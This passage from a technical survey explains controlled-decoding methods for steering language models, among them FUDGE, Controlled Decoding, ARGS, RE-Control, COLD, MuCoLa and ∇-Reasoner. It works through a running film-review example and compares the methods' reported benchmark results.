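It also explains how the unlisted word "ship" could become more likely in the "mysterious ship" example. FUDGE raises its probability if passages about mysterious ships tend to go on to mention listed words such as "Earth". GPT-2 might have written "ship" without steering, so the example only illustrates the effect. Comparing the word's probability with and without the guide would show whether the guide raised it.

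To measure success, Yang and Klein counted how many different words from a second, hidden list of related words appeared in each passage. Repeating the given words did not raise the score.

| Method | Hidden-list words per passage |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.22 |
| Weighted decoding | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.28 |
| PPLM | 0.48 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 |

Human judges found a larger difference, marking 74 percent of FUDGE's passages as on topic and 45 percent of PPLM's in direct comparisons. They also rated FUDGE slightly more fluent, at 4.16 against 4.05 out of 5. PPLM ran without ranking here, and its 45 percent is close to the 46.9 percent Dathathri and colleagues reported for updates alone, so the baseline was probably working properly. FUDGE took at most 15 minutes to write all 420 passages, while PPLM took a few hours on the same hardware.

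This is better evidence for forecasting than the couplets, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of how far ahead the guide predicts. FUDGE's guide was trained on 10 million passages, whereas PPLM's word lists involve no training, and the two methods intervene at different points. Weighted decoding adjusts token probabilities, as FUDGE does, but its fixed bonus is a crude score. A cleaner test would train FUDGE's network to predict whether a listed word comes next, and compare that version with the original.

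Yang and Klein also used FUDGE to steer a Spanish–English translation model towards formal English. This raised an automatic formality score from 0.41 to 0.48 and left BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, almost unchanged at about 22. Rewriting the finished translations with a separate style model raised formality to 0.97 but cut BLEU to 9.6, because the rewriting lost much of the meaning.

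### From labels to rewards

Controlled Decoding extends this approach from yes-or-no attributes to any numerical reward for a finished text. Mudgal and colleagues train a "prefix scorer" to estimate V, the expected reward if the frozen model completes the text, and compare two ways of training it.

CD-FUDGE lets the frozen model finish a text, scores the result, and uses that score as the training target for every prefix of the text. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, this training moves the scorer towards V. But each target is noisy because it is the score of one ending, not the average score over all possible endings.

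CD-Q sets the target for a prefix to the average of the scorer's own estimates after each possible next token, weighted by the model's probabilities, instead of relying on a single ending. It uses the true reward only when the text is complete. In the earlier film-review example, the chance of a positive review was 0.1 after "superb" and 0.6 after "dull", and each word had a probability of 0.5. Once the scorer has learned those two values, its target for the prefix before either word is always 0.35, whichever word the training text contains. CD-Q can also learn from texts that the frozen model didn't write, but errors in later estimates carry over into the targets for earlier ones.

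The trained scorer can guide single tokens by multiplying each token's probability by exp(λV). It can also choose among blocks of tokens. The frozen model writes K continuations of M tokens each, the scorer selects the best, and the process repeats from there.

Mudgal and colleagues tested both uses on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. Their first reward was the length of the response, which a program can measure exactly. Using CD-Q to choose among six blocks at a time produced responses about as long as keeping the longest of 50 complete responses, at about the same KL divergence. CD-FUDGE did much worse at choosing blocks, and its length predictions were noisier. Token-by-token control worked well with both scorers.

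The second reward measured how helpful and harmless a response was. Token-by-token control hardly improved on the baselines for this reward. Choosing among blocks helped substantially, although it didn't match choosing among complete responses. Results improved as the blocks grew, up to 32 tokens, the largest size tested.

Errors in the scorers probably explain much of this pattern. When Mudgal and colleagues tested them on pairs of complete responses, the scorers matched human preferences 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the reward model used to train them and 50 percent for guessing. A single token usually changes V only slightly, so errors of this size can easily hide the difference between two candidates. V tends to differ more between two blocks of 32 tokens.

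Scorers trained for PaLM 2-XXS also worked on larger PaLM 2 models, where CD-Q performed about as well as choosing among complete responses. Although V in theory depends on how a particular model continues the text, mostly the same prefixes may be promising for related models.

### Reward models and unfinished text

*ARGS* (2024) skips the training of a prefix scorer and applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. For each of the k most probable tokens, it computes

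score(token) = log p(token | prefix) + w × r(prefix + token)

where r is the reward model's score and w sets the strength. It then picks the highest-scoring token or samples according to the scores.

The difficulty lies in how reward models learn. Their training data consists of pairs of complete responses, one of which people preferred, and training minimises

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

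where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores for unfinished responses appear nowhere in this expression, which is why Rashid and colleagues could prove in 2024 that training leaves them arbitrary. If the reward model gave every fragment a score of zero, as in their example, ARGS would add the same bonus to every candidate until the last token.

ARGS still raised the average reward from −0.11 to 1.57 in a summarisation test by Rashid and colleagues. But studies disagree about how far a reward model's scores for unfinished text can be trusted. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* reports that these partial scores predict final ones well, with a correlation that rises steadily as the text grows. *TreeBoN* (2024) found little correlation for responses of more than 128 tokens when they were one third complete, even if they were cut at the end of a complete thought.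 The reward model and the length of the responses probably both matter, because the model is trained on complete texts and its partial scores depend on how it happens to generalise from them.

Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, also trains the reward model on pairs of prefixes. It cuts both responses after the same number of tokens and labels the start of the preferred response as the better prefix. This label will often be wrong for a particular pair, since a good response can start badly. With unlimited data the errors average out, and the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that the first one's completed response would be preferred to the second's. This probability reflects the endings in the preference data, which may differ from those the frozen model would write.

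A separate reward model scored 100 responses per task for each method:

| Method | Summaries (GPT-2 Large) | Dialogue (Llama-2-7B) | Instructions (Zephyr-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of ten drafts | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

PARGS clearly improved on ARGS for summaries. On dialogue, the difference between them was less than half a standard error, and choosing the best of ten drafts did far better than any of the guides.

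Writing ten drafts adds 900 percent to the computation needed to run either Llama-2-7B or GPT-2 Large, a much smaller language model. PARGS adds less computation because it only evaluates the reward model ten times per token, which adds 47 percent for Llama-2-7B and 430 percent for GPT-2 Large with the same reward model. Training on prefixes took about two hours for summaries, compared with one hour on a training set the size of the original data.

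Controlled Decoding's low scores are surprising, since it estimates the right quantity and ARGS doesn't. The reason may be that it was applied token by token, which was also the weak point in Mudgal and colleagues' dialogue test. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used different scores to choose among blocks of a summary and found the opposite order. ARGS's score gave an average reward of 3.55, and a forecast trained in FUDGE's way gave 4.05.

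### The average ending or the best one

Rashid and colleagues put their 2025 proposal, to score a prefix by the best text it can lead to, into practice in a method called FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment). Searching every possible ending is impossible, so FaRMA trains its network to satisfy a local rule:

V_best(prefix) = the highest V_best(prefix + token) over all tokens

Applying the rule repeatedly carries the reward of the best complete text back to the first token. Training alternates between comparing complete responses in the usual way and reducing the squared difference between the two sides of the rule.

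FaRMA's network also produces scores for the whole vocabulary in one pass, much as a language model produces logits. On 100 summaries written by a Llama-3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, FaRMA reached an average reward of 2.05 in 5 minutes. PARGS reached 1.56 in 31 minutes, ARGS 1.46 in 32 and Controlled Decoding 1.15 in 29. The unsteered model scored 0.98 in 2 minutes. A network that estimates average rewards could use the same design, so the gain in speed doesn't depend on scoring by the best ending. The experiment doesn't show how much of the higher reward came from the new rule.

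Scoring by the best ending doesn't account for how likely that ending is. In the film-review example, a positive ending is possible after both "superb" and "dull", so both would get the highest score, even though the model reaches a positive ending six times as often after "dull".

Which score is closer to correct depends on the strength of the steering. Suppose the aim is to multiply the probability of each finished text by exp(βr), where r is its reward and β sets the strength. The exact rule then weights each prefix by the average of exp(βr) over the frozen model's endings. In Rashid and colleagues' counterexample, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4:

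| Strength β | Weight of the prefix leading to 6 or −6 | Weight of the prefix leading to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 202 | 55 |

The reliable prefix, which the average reward favors, is better under gentle steering, but the risky prefix, which the best ending favors, becomes better once β exceeds about 0.34. The average reward and the reward of the best ending are therefore approximations that suit different steering strengths. Estimating the average of exp(βr) directly would avoid having to choose between them. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo does roughly this before it resamples unfinished drafts.

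### Following a forecast's gradient

A forecast can also replace the one-step score in gradient steering. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, train a network of two or three layers to estimate V from the frozen model's hidden activations. They sample responses from the unsteered model, score them with a reward model, and use each prefix's estimate as the target for the one before it. During generation, their method RE-Control starts with a correction u of zero and repeats the update

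u ← u + α∇V(z + u)

Here z is the current activation and α is the step size. The update resembles PPLM's but uses the expected final reward instead of the score for the next token. It also takes much less compute, because the gradient passes only through the small network.

In their experiments, Kong and colleagues changed only the last layer's activation. The model multiplies this activation by a matrix W, which has one row W_x for each token x, to get the logits. The correction therefore changes the next token's probabilities but not the key-value cache, so it affects later text only through the token the model picks.

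Whether the correction favours the right tokens depends on the shape of the learned function. The value of a prefix s is the average of V(s + x) over the possible next tokens. If only the token probabilities in that average changed with z, the gradient would be

∇V = Σₓ p(x | s) × (V(s + x) − V(s)) × W_x

This raises the logits of tokens that lead to better endings than average. In the film-review example it equals 0.125 × (W_dull − W_superb), which correctly shifts probability from "superb" to "dull". But training fits the network to the value of V only at activations that occur, and two networks can agree at all those points while their gradients differ. The learned gradient may instead move z towards activations typical of promising conversations, whether or not the tokens it favours would improve this one. That could be one reason RE-Control did worse than a fixed vector in the style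 tests by Kunda and colleagues.

Kong and colleagues' own results were better. They tested Vicuna-7B on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and Llama-3-8B on questions from Reddit. Each cell gives the average reward, the share of comparisons won, and the running time in hours.

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.89 / 57.6% / 0.60 | −4.64 / 56.3% / 0.13 |
| Fixed vector | 5.91 / 64.3% / 0.65 | −4.49 / 57.0% / 0.15 |
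| Prompting | 5.91 / 66.0% / 0.69 | −4.45 / 59.6% / 0.13 |
| Controlled Decoding | 6.11 / 74.6% / 32.13 | −4.41 / 64.0% / 12.16 |
| RE-Control | 6.21 / 75.6% / 0.85 | −4.39 / 71.0% / 0.21 |
| RE-Control and prompting | 6.27 / 80.3% / 0.93 | −4.14 / 77.0% / 0.24 |

RE-Control matched or beat Controlled Decoding in a small fraction of the time, and adding a prompt improved it further. But on a third model, Falcon-7B, Controlled Decoding had a much higher average reward than RE-Control (4.40 against 3.51), though it won a smaller share of comparisons (49.6 against 58.0 percent).

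Training the value function takes a lot of data. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) points out that Kong and colleagues used 349,000 prompts for one of their datasets and had to store the activations. Those activations would take up about 286 gigabytes, assuming one 100-token response per prompt and 4,096 two-byte numbers per token.

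Later methods keep the basic design but change the training or the target. RE-Control's value function learns only from numerical rewards, so *Pref-CTRL* (2026) adds training terms that compare the activations of preferred and rejected responses. *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) aims for a chosen intensity instead of the highest possible score, so a user who wants mild humour can ask for a middle value.

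### Reward-weighted guidance

All these guides need new training when the reward changes. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, avoid this by training one language model that can write with or without a description of the finished text's properties. By Bayes' rule, the expected reward after choosing token x is

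Q(x) = Σ_y r(y) × p(y | s) × p(x | s, y) / p(x | s)

where y is a possible set of properties and r(y) is its reward. The ratio shows how much more often x comes next in texts with those properties than in texts generally. In the film-review example, let a positive review have a reward of 1 and a negative one a reward of 0. The chance of a positive review before the choice is 0.35, and "superb" comes next in one seventh of positive reviews but half of all reviews. Q is therefore 0.35 × (1/7) / (1/2), or 0.1, which matches the value of V after "superb" without a separate prefix scorer.

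The practical method makes several approximations. It samples a few sets of properties from real examples, ignoring the prefix, and standardises their rewards so that above-average sets count positively and below-average ones negatively. It then takes a weighted sum of the log ratios, using the standardised rewards as weights. Using logarithms understates the value of tokens that are very useful for some outcomes and useless for others. Each sampled set of properties also requires another pass through the model for every token.

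Peysakhovich and Berman tested the method on molecules written as strings of characters. They used 24 rewards, such as one for keeping a molecule's weight near a target while limiting certain chemical groups. On their scale, 0 is the unsteered model's average reward and 1 is the reward for an ideal set of properties, which may not be chemically possible.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Guidance with 2 sampled sets | 0.16 |
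| Guidance with 8 sampled sets | 0.44 |
| Guidance with 64 sampled sets | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 steps | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.76 |
| Asking directly for the ideal properties | 0.73 |

Guidance with eight sets roughly matched 500 steps of reinforcement learning without changing the model's weights. But when the ideal properties were known, asking for them directly usually worked better. Guidance is more useful when a user can state the trade-offs but not the best combination, or when the ideal properties rarely occur together. For one reward that balanced two conflicting properties, asking directly scored −0.14 and guidance scored about 0.6.

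Peysakhovich and Berman didn't test the method on prose, so it is unknown whether it would help with tone or topic. They argue that common datasets of rated responses offer few real trade-offs, since a response can easily be both funny and helpful.

### Why forecasts go wrong

Most forecasts assume that the frozen model will write the rest of the text, but the guide will steer later tokens too. This assumption causes no error if the aim is to sample from p(x|a) and the forecasts are exact, but it does when a user steers harder. In the film-review example, strong later steering brought the chance of a positive review to 0.50 after "superb" and 0.93 after "dull". This shrinks the advantage of "dull" from a factor of six to less than two, but a forecast trained on unsteered text would still favour it sixfold.

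Liu, Li and colleagues address this by retraining the guide on text it has already steered. Their method, Iterative Value Refinement, first samples four responses per prompt from the unsteered model and trains a value function on their rewards. It then generates new responses guided by that function and trains again. When the value function chose among blocks, the second round raised the average reward from 2.8 to 3.1 on dialogue, but only from 4.25 to 4.3 on summaries. A third round on dialogue added about 0.05. The full method used eight times as much training computation as FUDGE's approach, so sampling more responses in a single round may often be a better use of computation.

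Updating only part of a system can make its predictions out of date. Peysakhovich and Berman tried alternating between guidance and reinforcement learning and found the procedure unstable. They think the model's predictions for given properties no longer matched the molecules it had learned to write.

Steering also produces prefixes that were rare in training, so the guide has had little chance to learn about them. Choosing high-scoring tokens makes this worse because it favours tokens that the guide overrates. If ten tokens are equally good and the guide's errors follow a normal distribution, the top-scoring token is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. In a summarisation test by Liu, Li and colleagues, the rewards of three earlier methods began to fall once the KL divergence passed 0.4 per token, while the team's retrained guide still performed well at 0.8. Restricting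 the choice to the frozen model's most probable tokens reduces the problem, but it also rules out good texts that the model would rarely write.

Rare attributes are hard to learn because the training data contains few successes. Suppose one token doubles the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.4. About 40 sampled endings after each candidate would separate the two rates by two standard errors. If the token doubles the chance from 0.001 to 0.002, the same test needs about 12,000 endings per candidate, even though the exact rule gives the token the same twofold advantage. Networks need fewer samples because they learn from similar prefixes, but they still need some successful examples.

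Yang and Klein got around the shortage by splitting the couplet task into three conditions that were each common enough to learn. This works only if the attribute has such parts and they are nearly independent. Another option is to collect examples from a different model. Liu, Li and colleagues trained one value function on responses from a safety-trained Llama-3 model and another on responses from a version without those restrictions, then used each to steer the safety-trained model on prompts designed to get harmful answers. Its share of safe responses rose from 92.9 to 96.1 percent with the first function and to 97.5 percent with the second. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest the unrestricted model's responses were more varied. The safety-trained model rarely gives a harmful answer, so its responses contain few examples of what the guide should prevent.

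## Sending gradients back through a whole continuation

A trained forecast is a substitute for text that doesn't exist yet. Another option is to draft that text, score the whole draft, and backpropagate from the score to every token, including the first. PPLM's gradient omits effects on later tokens only because its score stops at the next token.

### How a later word reaches an earlier one

Because words are discrete, most of these methods replace each word of the draft with a soft token, a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The language model receives each soft token as a weighted average of word embeddings, as it does with PPLM's stand-in for the next token. With a soft token at every position, one backward pass computes the direction in which to change each of them.

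In the earlier film review example, suppose two words are left open: "Unlike the rest of the film, the opening was ___. The rest was ___." The first word is "superb" or "dull", with equal probability. The second is "thrilling" or "tedious", and the review is positive only if the second word is "thrilling". The model gives "thrilling" a probability of 0.1 after "superb" and 0.6 after "dull", which matches the earlier numbers.

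Suppose the draft contains "superb" and "tedious", and the objective is the draft's log-likelihood plus a bonus λ for a positive review. The bonus pushes the second word towards "thrilling". The first word feels this push only indirectly, through the likelihood of what follows it. If the second soft token gives "thrilling" a weight of q, then changing "superb" to "dull" changes the log-likelihood of the later text by about

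q × log(0.6/0.1) + (1 − q) × log(0.4/0.9) = 2.60q − 0.81

At q = 0 this is negative, because "superb" fits "tedious" better. It turns positive once q passes 0.31, and the opening moves towards "dull". A classifier applied only up to the first open word would have kept pushing towards "superb".

The gradient depends on one draft, whereas the value function averages over all the endings the model might write. The search can therefore get stuck at that draft. While the opening is still "superb", the bonus has to outweigh the model's preference for "tedious", which is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. But the draft with "dull" and "thrilling" is better overall when λ exceeds log(0.9/0.6), or 0.41. For any λ between those values, small steps from the original draft never reach the better one. Adding noise or starting from several drafts can help.

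### DeLorean and a known ending

In the simplest case, the later text already exists. *Back to the Future* (2020) introduced DeLorean, which fills a gap in a story. In one example, Ray is making his daughter a swing, and in a later sentence he runs to make sure she is okay. DeLorean has to write the sentence in between.

It starts with an ordinary continuation of the opening, a fixed number of tokens long, and stores the logits at each position. It then alternates between two passes. The backward pass computes how probable the known ending is after the current draft, and moves the logits at every position along the gradient of that log-probability. The forward pass goes through the draft from left to right, computes the language model's own logits for each position, and mixes them with the adjusted ones:

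new logits = γ × (model's logits) + (1 − γ) × (adjusted logits)

PPLM mixes two sets of logits in the same way to keep its text fluent. DeLorean also uses each mixed soft token as input for the next position, so a change early in the sentence alters the model's predictions for the rest. Every round yields one candidate sentence, and BERT picks the candidate that fits best between its neighbours.

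The experiments used the 345-million-parameter GPT-2. Crowdworkers rated how well each sentence fitted the opening, the ending, and both together. The ratings below run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Fits the opening | Fits the ending | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, best of 20 ranked drafts | 0.474 | 0.238 | 0.236 |
| DeLorean | 0.522 | 0.325 | 0.297 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task | 0.510 | 0.375 | 0.314 |
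| Human writers | 0.879 | 0.823 | 0.783 |

The ranked drafts are the useful comparison because they came from the same frozen model, with the ending in its prompt, and went through the same BERT ranking. The gradient improved the fit with the ending by more than a third, but its advantage in direct comparisons was small. Raters preferred DeLorean 27 percent of the time and the ranked drafts 23 percent, and judged the rest equal.

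### COLD: noisy steps on every position

DeLorean's alternating passes make it hard to say what the method is aiming for. Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, replaced them with a single quantity, the energy, which adds up everything the text should satisfy:

E(y) = −(λ₁f₁(y) + λ₂f₂(y) + …),  with p(y) ∝ exp(−E(y))

Each f scores the whole text y on one constraint, and each λ sets that constraint's weight. If the constraints are log p(y) from the language model and log p(a|y) from a classifier, both with weight 1, then the resulting distribution is the target from Bayes' rule. Increasing the classifier's weight raises p(a|y) to a higher power.

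COLD keeps a soft token at every position and repeats one update on all of them together:

new soft text = soft text − η × (gradient of E) + noise

This is Langevin dynamics, with the same form as the image-generation update by Nguyen and colleagues, including the noise that PPLM leaves out. COLD takes 2,000 steps and gradually reduces the noise, so it explores many drafts early and converges on one later. For a sentence such as "The ___ has eight legs", one constraint is the probability that the model gives to "has eight legs" after the soft text. The gradient of this constraint moves the soft text toward words that make that ending more likely.

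The result is still a blend of words at each position, and taking the most probable word from each blend can give clumsy text. COLD therefore chooses the final words in another left-to-right pass. At each position, it takes the language model's most probable next words, given the words chosen so far, and picks the one with the highest soft logit. For some tasks, it also adds required words to the candidates.

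Qin and colleagues tested COLD on the same kind of story gap, this time with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL. Crowdworkers rated 200 examples from 1 to 5.

| Method | Grammar | Fits the opening | Fits the ending | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right writing | 4.57 | 3.95 | 2.68 | 2.70 |
| DeLorean | 4.30 | 4.23 | 2.83 | 2.87 |
| COLD | 4.44 | 4.00 | 3.06 | 2.96 |

The left-to-right method never saw the ending, so its score of 2.68 shows how well a sentence fits by chance. COLD scored 3.06, a modest improvement, and led DeLorean by 0.23 points. When crowdworkers rated the full COLD method again on 125 examples, it scored 2.88 for fit with the ending. Its lead over DeLorean is therefore not much larger than the 0.18-point difference between its own two ratings.

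That smaller test also measured the effect of removing each constraint separately. Without the constraint that predicts the ending, the fit with the ending fell from 2.88 to 2.75. Without a simpler constraint, which rewards words that also occur in the ending, it fell to 2.73. Repeating some of the ending's vocabulary therefore helped about as much as making the ending probable. Removing either constraint raised the grammar rating by roughly 0.4 points, which shows how much the constraints reduced fluency.

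### Blends that match no real words

A soft text can score well even if no real text near it does. For example, if "cold" lies at −1 and "warm" at +1 in a one-dimensional embedding, and the classifier gives its highest score at 0, the gradient leads to an equal blend of the two words. Converting that blend into either word loses the gain in score.

Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, ran into a more general version of this problem. In early trials, most low-energy texts were garbled. Their method, MuCoLa, stores one embedding per position instead of a set of probabilities. After every noisy gradient step, it moves each embedding to the nearest one that belongs to a real word, so the language model and the classifier always score actual text. The drawback is that this projection undoes any step that leaves an embedding closer to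 its current word than to any other.

Embeddings also save memory. A soft token has one entry for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, whereas an embedding in GPT-2 Large has 1,280 entries. On the same hardware, MuCoLa could handle texts of up to 500 tokens, while a version with soft tokens ran out of memory beyond 20.

MuCoLa replaces COLD's fixed weights with thresholds, such as a toxicity probability below 0.01. The weight of a constraint grows while the text violates it and shrinks towards zero once the text satisfies it. Once the weight reaches zero, the energy contains only the language model's likelihood, and the classifier no longer affects the updates to the text.

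On the non-toxic prompts that Liu and colleagues used for DExperts, MuCoLa reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 52.0 to 8.8 percent. DExperts reduced it to 11.8 percent and FUDGE to 37.1 percent. MuCoLa's average perplexity was 29.9, compared with 25.5 for plain GPT-2 and 38.2 for DExperts. In a sentiment test with PPLM's 15 openings, MuCoLa with two classifiers made 96.0 percent of 20-token continuations positive, about the same share as DExperts, with roughly half the perplexity.

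These are good results for a frozen model, but, like the earlier tests of toxicity and tone, they provide little evidence about attributes that depend on the ending. MuCoLa also used a stronger classifier than PPLM did. In a harder test, MuCoLa had to produce a positive continuation containing a word with negative associations, or the reverse. A text can do this by setting up a contrast, but MuCoLa failed about 90 percent of the time.

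### Whether the samplers reach their target

COLD and MuCoLa are meant to sample each text with probability proportional to exp(−E). The noise term in Langevin dynamics makes this possible for smooth quantities under the right conditions, but Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* that neither method does it for text, however long it runs.

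COLD samples from a distribution over all possible blends, and the share of that distribution near a given text can differ considerably from the text's own probability. MuCoLa uses only the slope of the energy at real words, which doesn't determine how much the energy differs between them. On the earlier line with words at −1 and +1, an energy of (3x − x³)/2 equals −1 at the first word and 1 at the second, so the first should appear e², or about 7.4, times as often. But the slope is zero at both words, so MuCoLa would jump between them on noise alone and visit each half the time.

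Du and colleagues measured the error in a toy language model with a two-word vocabulary, small enough for an exact calculation. COLD ended up far from the intended distribution. MuCoLa came close for some step sizes but never matched it exactly. Its smaller error may explain why it usually produces better text than COLD.

The standard repair is the Metropolis–Hastings test. The sampler treats each step from text x to text x′ as a proposal, and accepts it with probability

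min(1, [π(x′) × q(x | x′)] / [π(x) × q(x′ | x)])

where π is the target probability and q is the chance of proposing that step. In the two-word example the sampler would always accept a move to the more probable word, and accept the reverse move about 14 percent of the time, which restores the ratio of 7.4. Computing q for MuCoLa itself isn't feasible, because it would mean finding the probability that a noisy vector lands in the region nearest each word. Du and colleagues instead score every real word by its distance from the point where the gradient step would land, and draw the proposal from those scores.

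In experiments, the corrected samplers generally produced more fluent text that followed the constraints better, although exact sampling doesn't guarantee better text, since an inexact sampler can have useful biases. Some of the faults in COLD's and MuCoLa's output therefore probably come from the sampling rather than from scoring the whole text.

### Length and running time

A method that revises all positions together must first fix the number of positions. In a line of verse, this determines where the rhyme will fall. FUDGE could delay a rhyme by adding a word, but with a preset length, adding a word means removing another. If the preset tokens end mid-sentence, DeLorean and COLD let the language model finish the sentence, and no constraint acts on the added words. MuCoLa's 50-token continuations often ended in repetitions, to which the language model assigns high probability.

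Kumar and colleagues report that MuCoLa takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary generation. COLD took 33.6 seconds per sentence with GPT2-XL in batches of 32. However, a method that looks at the whole draft doesn't necessarily make more updates than one that looks one token ahead. MuCoLa makes at most 250 updates per text, each covering every position. PPLM, at ten updates per token, makes 200 for a 20-token text and 500 for a 50-token text.

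### ∇-Reasoner: revise the draft, keep one token

The methods so far produce a text by revising it until it settles. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, returned to writing one token at a time, and used the gradient of a complete draft to choose each token. Their method works as follows:

1. The language model completes the answer from the current prefix, and the program stores the logits at every position.
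2. Gradient descent adjusts all these logits to raise λ × (reward) + log-likelihood, where a reward model scores the whole answer.
3. The program samples the next token from the adjusted logits at the first position.
4. If this is the token already in the draft, it stays. If it differs, the language model writes a new continuation after it, and the program keeps the new token only if the complete answer gets a higher reward.
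5. The chosen token joins the prefix, and the process repeats for the following token.

∇-Reasoner uses a straight-through estimator to avoid scoring blends of words. The models receive the most probable word at each position, but the backward pass computes the gradient as if they had received the blend. The scores are therefore computed on real text, though the gradients are approximate.

Wang and colleagues split the push on the token at position i into three parts:

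log p(· | earlier text) + Σ_{j>i} ∂ log p(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)/∂yᵢ + λ × ∂r/∂yᵢ

The middle sum measures how token i affects the probability of the tokens after it. In the film review, this term turned "superb" into "dull" once the ending had changed. The last term carries the reward for the complete answer directly back to token i.

Step 4 tests the gradient's suggestion on text the model writes, which recovers some of what the value function measures. With one trial continuation, the test often rejects a good change but seldom accepts a bad one. Suppose a positive film review earns 1 and any other review earns 0. The good change, from "superb" to "dull", passes 54 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.9), and the opposite change passes 4 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.4).

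Wang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems. These are the percentages that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct solved:

| Method | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 71.2 | 43.0 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Most common of 8 answers | 76.6 | 55.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| Best of 8 answers by reward | 77.8 | 55.9 | 22.5 | 18.3 |
| RAP, a tree search | 80.2 | 54.6 | 1.6 | 12.5 |
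| ∇-Reasoner | 80.4 | 56.8 | 26.6 | 20.0 |

On the 500 problems in MATH-500, ∇-Reasoner solved 13 more than best of 8 and one more than RAP. RAP did very badly on the AIME competition problems, so ∇-Reasoner was more dependable. Taking the most common of eight answers did better than ∇-Reasoner on AIME 2025, both for this model and for its base version, despite the paper's claim that its method beats every other test-time method. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so neither lead means much.

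More direct evidence for the gradient comes from how often a new draft fails to beat the best one so far. The kth independent draft is the best so far with probability 1/k, so the expected failure rate over eight drafts is 66 percent. Wang and colleagues measured 66 to 67 percent without the gradient and 29 to 40 percent with it, depending on the model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because independent drafts start from the beginning of the answer, while ∇-Reasoner's usually start in the middle and keep a prefix that has already led to a good score. Resampling the same tokens from unadjusted logits would be a fairer baseline.

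Running this at every token would be very slow. ∇-Reasoner skips tokens where the model is confident or the gradient is small, reuses a stored gradient until one of the draft's words changes, and returns to ordinary generation after eight rollouts. With these shortcuts, it needed up to 40.2 percent fewer model calls than drawing eight answers. But a pass over an entire draft counts as one call, just like a pass that writes one token, although it involves much more arithmetic. The time saved depends on how well the hardware can process the draft in parallel.

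The paper lists three limitations. The abilities of the language model and the reward model seem to limit the results. The two models must share a vocabulary so that the gradient with respect to the reward model's input can be applied to the language model's logits. Software built to serve language models at scale would also need redesigning to run gradient descent during generation.

Wang and colleagues also prove that noisy gradient steps on a text would sample from the same distribution as a model trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The proof assumes that text can vary continuously, the assumption that caused trouble for COLD, and their algorithm adds no noise to its steps. The theorem therefore helps explain the idea behind the method but is less reliable for predicting its output.

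### GradCuit: changing what comes before the answer

*GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids soft words by adjusting hidden activations instead of the draft's tokens. It adds a short sentence after the prompt telling the model to think step by step, and adjusts that sentence's activations at a middle layer. The model can use these activations when predicting every token of the answer, so the gradient of each token's log-probability reaches them directly.

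After each complete answer, the same language model judges whether the final result is correct. If it accepts the answer, the process stops. If it rejects it, the reward is −1 and the program changes the activations to make the whole rejected answer less probable:

change in activations ∝ reward × Σ_t ∇ log p(x_t | earlier text, activations)

The model then writes a new answer, and the process repeats for up to ten updates. The judge doesn't have to be differentiable, because the reward only multiplies the gradient. However, the update leads away from a bad answer without indicating what a better one would be.

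GradCuit's accuracy averaged 64.5 percent over five models, three sets of questions and two answer formats, compared with 57.9 percent for ordinary step-by-step prompting and 62.1 percent for the best competing method. In an ablation with one answer format, accuracy was 60.5 percent with prompting alone, 62.0 with the added sentence, 64.2 when the activations moved in random directions, and 66.6 with the gradient. More than half of the improvement in the ablation therefore came from the extra sentence and from trying again after a rejection. Yu and colleagues ran each setting once, which makes the smaller differences uncertain, but the gradient beat random directions in 14 of 15 settings and tied in the other.

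### Diffusion language models

Whole-text gradients are awkward to use with left-to-right models, which have to write a draft before a classifier can score it. A masked diffusion language model has a provisional draft at every step. It starts with a fixed number of masked positions. At each step, it uses the words filled in so far, on both sides, to predict a distribution for each masked position, then fills in the positions it is most confident about. In its usual form, it doesn't change a word after filling it in, but its predictions for the other positions keep changing until the end.

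Reward guidance uses those predictions. At each step it completes the text provisionally, with sampled words, averaged embeddings or something between the two. A reward model scores the completed text, and the gradient of the score gives a guidance vector for every masked position:

guided logits = model's logits + guidance vector

A word at the end of the text can therefore influence one at the beginning, or be generated before it. Running time is again the difficulty, because each new word changes the text and requires another forward and backward pass through the reward model. Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *FastGuide*, looked for parts of this computation to reuse.

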